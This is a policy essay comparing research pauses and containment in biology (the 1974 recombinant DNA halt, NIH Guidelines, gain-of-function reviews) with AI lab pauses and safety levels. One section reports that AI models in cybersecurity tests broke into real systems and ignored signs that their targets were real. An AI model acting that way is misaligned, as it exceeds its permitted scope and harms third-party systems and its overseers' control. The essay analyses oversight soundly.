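Critics argue that NIH bypassed its own funding pause. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, describes the Wuhan work as gain-of-function research that NIH kept funding during the pause. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has long campaigned on the subject, describes an informal committee of NIH scientists that let a proposal through in 2016 without deeper checks. Whichever reading of the definition is right, NIH both funded the project and decided whether the pause covered it, a weakness of any funding suspension in which the funder classifies its own grants.

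### Heritable genome editing after 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Such changes are heritable, meaning the girls could pass them on to their children. In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on using heritable editing to make babies. They exempted laboratory research that would not lead to a pregnancy, and the editing of body cells to treat disease.

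"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (Lander et al., 2019) proposed that each government pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, rather than sign an international treaty. Each could then decide for itself after giving public notice and consulting others. Governments did not adopt the plan as a common commitment, so the moratorium never had a start date, a list of halted projects or an end date. Some scientists also opposed any clinical use for the time being but preferred strict regulation, partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce a moratorium or would know when to lift it.

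National rules did more than voluntary moratoria to restrain the clinical use of edited embryos. Beginning in 2015, the US Congress used its annual spending laws to bar the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for edited babies in 2019, Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. China already had guidelines against what He Jiankui did, but they carried no clear criminal penalty. A court eventually sent him to prison for three years for practicing medicine illegally. He had hidden his work from most of his colleagues, so their disapproval could not restrain him.

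### The suspensions of 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped considering new grants for such research. In June, *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) announced that NIH would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

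In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis grants among a total of more than 40, a higher figure than earlier press reports had given. Its count is consistent with the widely repeated claim that roughly half the projects concerned tuberculosis. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had also written to the White House flagging another 172 awards for possible suspension.

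Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an odd main target for a pandemic policy. Twelve of the 22 awards were on the list because of a clause about making microbes resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Treatment Action Group replied that the projects studied resistance that already exists in nature, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list that NIH's reviewers considered safe.

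NIH gave a different account. In a post that OncoDaily republished as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said its staff had been asked only to identify projects that might meet the definition, and had wrongly shortened the list by judging which ones did. Memoli had therefore ordered a temporary pause of the full list. Pausing all doubtful projects and reviewing them afterward is reasonable in an emergency, if the review is quick.

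The White House missed its own deadline of September 2, 2025, for the new policy and released it on July 28, 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In September 2026, the 40 projects were still on hold, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), while agencies had 120 days to write the detailed guidance.

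Tuberculosis campaigners and the 40 organizations that signed a letter led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) had an obvious interest in objecting. The letter called the suspended work essential to public health. But people who wanted tighter controls also criticized the list of suspended projects. Britschgi reports that they complained it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi and almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of defeating the order by not reporting their most dangerous projects. He offered no direct proof of motive. If he is right about the omissions, though, the suspension stopped mostly low-risk work and in practice exempted the experiments that had prompted it.

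### Why the 1974 halt held

A common explanation is that few laboratories could do the work, but it probably mattered more that Cohen and Boyer, whose methods and materials newcomers wanted, had signed the letter themselves. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that the small size of the field made agreement easier. Yet the techniques had just become much simpler, and the requests for plasmids show that newcomers were preparing to enter the field.

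The leaders of the field also built support before publishing the letter. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how committee member Daniel Nathans presented the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium two months before publication, to general agreement. Another member, David Baltimore, did the same in the United States. By July, scientists who ignored the letter would have been defying people who might review their papers and grant applications. Academics also had little to gain from secret experiments, because they were rewarded for publishing.

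Suspicion persisted despite peer pressure. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled hearing a complaint that the Americans were running a "closed shop", exploring their own early results while persuading everyone else to wait. The moratorium's short term helped contain such fears. Seven months is a small part of a research career, and European scientists could see the end approaching. They also had a say in what came next, making up almost a quarter of those at Asilomar.

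The committee's wording of the exit condition, "some resolution of the outstanding questions," deserves less credit than it usually gets, because it could have meant almost anything. The condition had force because the people who had called the halt wanted to get back to work and organized a meeting for a set date. The officials in charge of the 2025 suspensions also had a deadline, but they lost nothing by missing it.

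NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could have cut off funding to anyone who ignored the letter, though it never had to. Many scientists also feared that legislators would restrict their work if they didn't restrain themselves.

The claim that little money was at stake is only partly true. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the patent covered methods that already worked, so Stanford could pursue it without performing any of the deferred experiments. Restraint weakened once speed began to matter. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the post-Asilomar rules during the race to clone insulin. However, Grace found that companies generally followed those rules more rigorously than universities did, although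 companies were not required to. Competition does not always lead researchers to abandon restraint, but those observing the 1974 halt never faced a race like the one to clone insulin.

Skeptics say the 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments held because scientists gave up so little, and they have a good case. The committee kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it, and most of the field could carry on. Some researchers did have to put off important experiments, and Europeans feared falling further behind. But recombinant DNA also turned out to be fairly safe, so no one learned whether the same scientists would have agreed to stop for ten years if the evidence had pointed to danger. The halt is good evidence that a small profession can keep a brief and narrow promise, but not that it could keep a long or broad one.

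### The six-month pause that AI labs did not take

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signers wanted labs to use the pause to develop shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

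No leading lab announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not present this as compliance, and he complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. That month Musk unveiled an AI lab, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter.

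"Pause Giant AI Experiments" had almost none of the advantages of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Paul Berg's committee included the people who would have to stop, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. The proposed pause applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can measure how powerful a model will be before training it. Only OpenAI was known to have a model at that level, so the pause would have stopped OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Violations would also have been harder to detect, because a biologist who performed a forbidden experiment would have wanted to publish it, while an AI lab can train a model in private and profit from it without describing how.

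### Preparing for a pause

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signers from these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

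This time many of the signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would have to stop their own work. In an early tally, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed that almost no one from SpaceX, which owns xAI, had signed. The letter stopped no projects and set no length for a moratorium. It is better understood as an attempt to create the conditions that the 2023 letter lacked, above all a way for each company and country to see whether the others were keeping a promise.

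Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the signers were "softpedaling". In his view, engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once. The mild wording gained signatures by asking for less, much like Berg's decision to keep the list of experiments short.

### A waiting period between models

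In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposed wait reflects a concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones at an increasing rate.

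Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If a lab produced a much stronger model every six months, the proposed law would deny it each model's help for a third to a half of the time before the next one, compared with about 8 percent under Anthropic's own rule. The company evidently accepts a modest delay alone but wants competitors bound before it accepts a longer one. In the terms used for biology, it has begun a very small voluntary moratorium and is asking for a legal one.

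Amodei's plan does well on several of the conditions that mattered in 1974. The wait is short and ends after a fixed number of days, so no official has to finish a report before work can resume. But it would end even if testers found something alarming on the last day, unless another rule allowed them to extend it. Violations would be much harder to detect than in biology, because the restricted activity is a lab's use of its own model on its own computers. Someone would have to look inside the company, and the plan includes outside evaluators for this. Legislators would also have to define "much stronger" so that a lab could not avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements.

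Opponents object first to who is calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his call. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The complaint echoes the "closed shop" of 1974, because a halt that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture over its earlier proposals. A law written by Congress and enforced by people independent of the labs would answer part of this objection, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his ideas have been poorly received outside his own company.

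Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each month of delay could lead to many deaths, and he has to argue that the time gained prevents something worse. A national law could also let labs in countries without one take the lead. *Pacing the Frontier* concedes this by asking for an international effort.

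Others fear that a short pause would grow into a long one. Even an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter vowed to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Past pauses in biology give that fear some basis. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, the funding pause of 2014 lasted more than three years, and the tuberculosis projects were still waiting over a year after NIH suspended them. A waiting period that expires automatically is safer in this respect than an open-ended pause, as long as the law doesn't let officials renew it whenever they are unsure.

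## Expert committees and graded containment for recombinant DNA

The 1974 halt on certain recombinant DNA experiments gave way to graded containment. Scientists could do most experiments if the safeguards matched the suspected hazard, and only the most worrying ones stayed off limits. AI labs have since adopted a similar approach, and Anthropic modeled its safety levels on those biologists use.

### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

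The February 1975 conference brought together 150 people, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Yi writes that three working groups, on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of complex organisms, had assessed the main hazards beforehand. Grace notes that the organizers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda, an exclusion critics later counted among the ways the meeting shut out the public.

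According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference participants adopted two principles: scientists should make containment part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, described the laboratory conditions each level needed, and advised against doing a few experiments at all.

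The risk was difficult to estimate because nobody had any data. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the participants expected their estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as knowledge grew. Not everyone thought intuition was good enough. Stanley Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the final document, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

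### The 1976 Guidelines

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of 14 scientists first met the day after Asilomar ended. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, tells its early history in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). The committee asked NIH to use the Asilomar recommendations until it could write more detailed rules. When it circulated a draft in the summer of 1975, most of the critics who wrote in thought the draft was too lax. A subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the members voted item by item among three versions. They admitted that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known.

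The Guidelines that NIH released in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar conference's recommendations. For example, the conference's wording allowed scientists to put a harmless piece of the tumor virus SV40 into *E. coli* with minimal containment, while NIH required one of its two highest containment levels.

NIH defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches. P2 limited access during experiments and added safety cabinets for work that released many droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory had air locks or double doors at its entrance and ventilation that drew air inward. P4 was a sealed building or suite where scientists worked through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets.

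The more original idea was biological containment, which used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This safeguard still works if someone drops a flask or breaks a rule. The lowest grade, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that colonizes the human gut poorly. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA in nature. EK3 set the same limit but required animal tests to confirm it. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama built strains that could not make a cell wall without a chemical that the laboratory supplied. The group fed one such strain to rats and detected no surviving bacteria.

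The required combination of containment measures depended mainly on which organism the DNA came from. The committee assumed that DNA from closer relatives of humans was more dangerous, partly because their tissue is more likely to carry viruses that infect people.

| Source of the DNA | Safeguards for cloning unsorted fragments in *E. coli* K-12 |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
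| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Embryonic tissue often qualified for a lower level, and species that made toxins or carried disease needed a higher one.

NIH had considered simpler systems. Requiring P4 for every experiment would have effectively banned much of the field, because few P4 laboratories existed. Having a national committee judge every project without written rules would have taken enormous time and risked arbitrary decisions. A table of classes let most scientists look up their obligations before they applied for funding.

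### Cloning a rat gene

In the autumn of 1976, a biochemist with an NIH grant who wanted to isolate the rat gene for insulin would first have checked the list of forbidden experiments. It included cloning DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for potent toxins, giving microbes drug resistance they would not acquire naturally if this could undermine medical treatment, and releasing recombinant organisms into the environment. Ordinary rat DNA was not on the list.

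She plans to cut up all of the rat's DNA, put the fragments into bacteria and search the resulting colonies for the one she wants. Biologists call this a shotgun experiment. Rats are mammals but not primates, so she needs a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host. If her university has no P3 laboratory, she has to wait for one or borrow somebody else's. The national committee must also have certified the bacterium and the plasmid that will carry the DNA.

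Her university's biohazards committee, the forerunner of the IBC, certifies that the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training are adequate. The committee may ask for more containment than the Guidelines specify. At NIH, the panel of scientists that judges the merit of her grant application also independently assesses the hazard. NIH staff cannot release the money until the paperwork conforms to the rules, and NIH can end her funding if she breaks them later.

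The safeguards are heaviest when the biochemist knows least about her material, and she can reduce them by learning more. If she purifies the DNA until at least 99 percent of it is the part she wants, and it contains no harmful genes, she may go down one step, either to P2 or to EK1. With purified DNA she has to grow far fewer colonies, so she is less likely to clone something dangerous by accident. Once she has isolated the insulin gene and gathered evidence that the clone is harmless, she can ask NIH to let her continue at P2 with EK1. She can raise the containment level on her own authority but cannot lower it.

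If she had chosen the human insulin gene, she would usually have needed either an EK3 host, which did not yet exist, or a P4 laboratory.

### What the rules constrained

The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and delayed others that they allowed. NIH predicted that many permissible experiments would have to wait for suitable laboratories and certified hosts. Nobody seems to have counted how many did, or how many scientists chose an easier question instead.

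The race to make human insulin shows how the rules could change where and how research was done. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert traveled to Porton Down, a military research site in England, to use a P4 laboratory. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how the team ended up with rat insulin DNA, which had contaminated its samples. Genentech and its academic partners won the race with chemically synthesized genes, which faced much lighter requirements than genes from human cells. By the logic of the Guidelines, this was a good outcome because synthetic DNA cannot carry a hidden virus.

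### Relaxing the rules

In June 1977 a group of experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether *E. coli* K-12 could become dangerous. They concluded that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Foreign DNA also usually slows a bacterium's growth, so in theory natural rivals should outcompete the altered bacteria. NIH had calculated in 1976 that if a new organism made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or less than nine days for bacteria that divide every hour. The calculation does not cover the worrying cases in which foreign DNA helps the bacterium survive, for example by making it resistant to drugs.

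NIH proposed weaker rules in September 1977, held a public meeting that December, and published a 136-page revised proposal the following July. It mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. The final rules, issued in December 1978, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones.

From then on, anyone could propose an amendment. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the national committee discussed it in an open meeting. The agency changed the rules about every three months over the next few years, mostly by exempting more experiments, lowering more containment levels and requiring fewer approvals in advance. Grace found that by 2015 the Guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

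NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risk. In the best-known one, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that cloning had made the viral DNA far less infectious than the virus. Critics pointed out that some forms of the cloned DNA infected mice when the researchers injected it.

### Learning or capture

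The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists who wanted to proceed narrowed the question until they got a reassuring answer. At Falmouth they agreed that K-12 itself would not cause an epidemic. They were less certain whether K-12 could pass foreign DNA to hardier bacteria, but the public heard mainly about the agreement. The timing also looks suspicious because Congress was then considering a law that many biologists dreaded.

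The committee's membership supports the suspicion of capture. David Hogness, who led the first drafting group, ran a laboratory that cloned fruit fly DNA. Curtiss sat on the committee that certified weakened hosts while his group was building them. Rowe, who helped lead the risk experiment, was also a member. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, defended this arrangement by arguing that the committee needed people who understood the technique. That argument has some merit, especially in a field only a few years old, but Fredrickson could have found experts with less at stake, such as specialists in infectious disease.

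On the other hand, a captured committee would probably not have tightened its own draft in 1975 or gone well beyond Asilomar the next year. The 1976 rules also set out in advance how they could be relaxed, with containment starting at its highest and coming down only after a substantiated change in the assessed risk or the methods. When NIH weakened the rules in 1978, it also made the reviewers more independent. It expanded the national committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public health and the environment, and required each local committee to include two outsiders to represent the surrounding community.

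Later experience also supports the decision to relax the rules. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. He worked for the agency whose decisions he was defending, but little has emerged in the decades since to cast doubt on his claim.

The committee learned something true, but its makeup gave it more reason to look for evidence that the work was safe than that it was unsafe. This bias did little damage because the hazard turned out to be small, but it could do a lot of damage where the hazard is large.

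### Companies and Congress

The original Guidelines bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but a company spending its own money could ignore them. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Ford to find a way to apply the rules everywhere, and an interagency committee recommended a law the next year.

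Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses. They could not agree on the provisions, and none of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. New bills in 1978 also failed. Without a federal law, Maryland, New York State and a handful of university towns made the Guidelines mandatory. The towns included Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a board of residents had examined the question first.

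NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme instead and added it to the Guidelines in January 1980. A company could register its biosafety committee and submit experiments for review, and NIH would protect its trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. The rules restricted growing recombinant bacteria in volumes above 10 liters. Some companies asked permission to exceed that limit, and NIH approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

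These companies had reasons to cooperate. They expected to need FDA approval for their drugs, an accident could have revived the bills in Congress, and the rules became easier to follow every few months. The scheme never had to hold back a company that had a lot to gain from an experiment the committee considered too dangerous.

### Two breaches

In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was trying to clone the rat insulin gene. The team used the plasmid pBR322, which the national committee had endorsed but NIH had not yet certified. Nicholas Wade revealed the breach in *Science* that September. The researchers said they had believed the plasmid was approved and had destroyed the clones when they learned it was not. They then repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published the result. Some of them had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee.

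NIH certified pBR322 a few months later, so the breach probably endangered no one. It still showed that the system was weak at detecting violations. The local committee did not prevent the experiment, NIH did not inspect the laboratory at the time, and the public learned of it from a journalist.

In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat beta thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. The university's human-subjects committee had been considering his proposal for about a year. That July, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy without its approval, and neither appeared to benefit. The committee rejected the proposal the same month. Cline had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did.

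Cline resigned as head of his division and lost some of his federal grants. NIH also decided that for three years anyone reviewing his grant applications would see a report of what he had done. Going abroad had let him avoid his university's committee, but he still depended on NIH for money, so the agency could punish him for work it had neither funded nor approved. The penalties came too late to protect the two patients, and the threat of losing grants would have meant little to a researcher with a private fortune.

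### The end of the national committee and a new policy

As laboratory work became routine, the national committee spent more of its time on gene therapy, which the FDA also regulated. In July 1996, NIH first proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The committee survived in a smaller, advisory form. In August 2018, NIH proposed to simplify its oversight of gene therapy and return the focus of the Guidelines to laboratory safety. NIH's final notice ended the committee's role in April 2019. Its successor advises on emerging technologies but does not review individual experiments.

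The draft policy that NIH published in August 2026 would replace the Guidelines. The current rules apply based on the technique used, so a laboratory may need its committee's approval to add a harmless gene to a harmless bacterium but not to grow an unmodified pathogen. The new policy would instead apply to research that poses a known or potential risk to human health. It would cover microbes, toxins and prions, but not genetically modified plants.

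If an institution took any NIH money, not only money for recombinant work, the policy would cover all of its biohazard research. Companies and institutes that take no NIH money would still be exempt, the same gap Javits and Kennedy complained about fifty years earlier. NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage these organizations to comply voluntarily.

NIH's draft biosafety policy would loosen some current rules and tighten others. One committee member could approve several kinds of low-risk work without a full meeting, which NIH does not allow now. A first request to lower containment for the more dangerous microbes, in risk groups 3 and 4, would still go to NIH. Institutions would need NIH to approve a written promise to comply, renewed every four years. They would also have to post reports of all incidents on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. Outsiders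 must now request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary from a company that sells compliance training, also describes a proposed center to analyze the incident data. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### Safety levels at AI labs

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels loosely modeled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that pose no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 required better protection against theft and misuse for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a scale from low to critical risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*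 (2024) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

Each lab writes the levels, tests its own models (sometimes with outside help), and decides which level applies. In 1976, the biochemist also made the first assessment of her own experiment, but she used a table written by NIH, and other scientists checked her answer.

The timing also differs. NIH's levels depended on facts a scientist knew before starting, such as the species that supplied the DNA. An AI lab usually assigns a level after testing a model it has already trained, and a test may miss an ability that a more skilled tester would have found. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. The 1976 Guidelines likewise required starting at a high level when the risk was uncertain.

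The safeguards for recombinant DNA and AI correspond only roughly. Securing a model's files against theft resembles physical containment, since both are meant to keep something dangerous inside a building. But an AI lab also sells access to its model, so it needs filters that block dangerous requests, and a P3 laboratory has no equivalent. The counterpart of a weakened bacterium would be a model that remained harmless even if someone stole it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't achieve this, because a thief can often train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to what Curtiss did, although a capable model may work out some of what is missing or find it online.

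AI labs can also change their own rules. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting a trust the company created to represent its public mission. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and explain major changes, but it lets them set the content of the levels. NIH, by contrast, had to publish a proposed change, take comments and hold an open meeting before deciding.

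Some changes have made the frameworks stricter or broader. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Others have loosened them. Shortly before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from some of its own employees. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of reducing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, whereas NIH never let a scientist work at P2 because a rival was doing so.

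The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that the third version dropped this promise as a unilateral commitment and replaced it mainly with public safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors continued. But NIH lowered its requirements in 1978 because experts thought the experiments were safer than they had feared, whereas Anthropic did not claim to have found that powerful models were safer. A framework that depends on competitors' behavior is likely to weaken during a race, when it would be most useful.

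### Models that left the test environment

In the summer of 2026, containment failed during safety testing. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

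In biological terms, the error was a failure of physical containment, like an air lock left open. NIH assumed such failures would happen, so it required weakened bacteria as well as sealed rooms. The AI tests lacked a reliable second barrier, such as a model that stops when it sees signs that its targets are real. Anthropic found that its models had discounted such signs and continued their tasks. It judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt by the models to hide it.

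These incidents also show that testing a model first and assigning its level afterward leaves the test itself without a containment level. In biology, an experiment to find out whether a virus is dangerous needs containment based on the worst plausible result. A test of whether a model can break into computers should likewise start under the strictest isolation available, whatever level the model has been given for ordinary use. Someone other than the testers should check that isolation before the test begins, as NIH did when it inspected P4 laboratories.

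## Federal review of gain-of-function research

Under NIH's recombinant DNA rules, reviewers mostly decide how a laboratory should contain an experiment. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous raises the prior question of whether anyone should do it at all. American officials had to consider that question in 2011, after two teams had already finished such research.

### The bird flu papers

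H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all had caught it from birds. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether the virus could start to spread between people. Fouchier's team altered the virus's genes, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic, and the hybrid also spread between ferrets. NIH had funded both projects after ordinary scientific review.

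The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

The board reversed itself in March 2012. After a two-day meeting on revised versions of the papers, its members voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm, and that health officials could use the mutations to recognize dangerous strains in nature. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught his virus through the air, and the government had found no practical way to share the details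 only with people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained to NIH that its choice of speakers had tilted the meeting toward publication.

By then the board could influence only who learned about the work, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

Experts still disagree about the benefits of this kind of gain-of-function research. Seven of the eight experts interviewed for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, although one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments.

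### The 2017 framework

After the bird flu dispute, the government moved review earlier, to the point when an agency decides whether to fund a project. It issued its first policy in March 2012, and Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two more documents from February 2013. These early policies relied on lists of pathogens, which are easy to apply but don't cover anything new.

In 2016, during the funding pause on gain-of-function research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended extra review for any experiment that could produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen. It also urged the government to find a way to oversee this research regardless of who funded it. The health department's December 2017 framework adopted the recommendation for extra review but covered only research that the department funds. No other agency created its own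 review process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025).

The framework applies to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. It is enhanced when someone increases its transmissibility or virulence. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) notes that the framework excludes surveillance, naturally occurring viruses, and vaccine work such as making fast-growing strains.

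Staff at the agency considering a grant had to refer the project to a review group inside the health department if they "reasonably anticipated" that the research would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the department's emergency agency, coordinated the group. Its members considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely.

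The group then made a recommendation, which the funding agency could accept or reject. The agency, which had also started the process, made the final decision and reported it to the group and to the White House science office.

In practice that agency was usually the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that funds and conducts the most research on potential pandemic pathogens. A NIAID program officer picked out proposals that might qualify, and a NIAID committee decided which to refer. A scientist whose proposal qualified could go to departmental review, remove or change the risky part, or submit a new proposal. The department's count would include only scientists who chose departmental review.

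### Four projects in seven years

The department reviewed four projects under the framework, all of which had already passed NIH's scientific review. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record, gives these outcomes:

| Project | Referred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | 2018 | Funded with changes |
| How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | 2018 | Funded with changes |
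| NIH's network of influenza research centers | 2019 | Enhancement work refused, other work funded |
| Not disclosed | 2024 | Enhancement work refused, nothing funded |

The two projects from 2018 were older than the framework. NIH had first funded them in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped their enhancement experiments. The review group found no safer method that would work equally well and recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. NIAID wrote these changes into the grants and released the money in 2019. GAO checked the documents and found that the grant conditions, which included additional reporting requirements, matched the group's advice.

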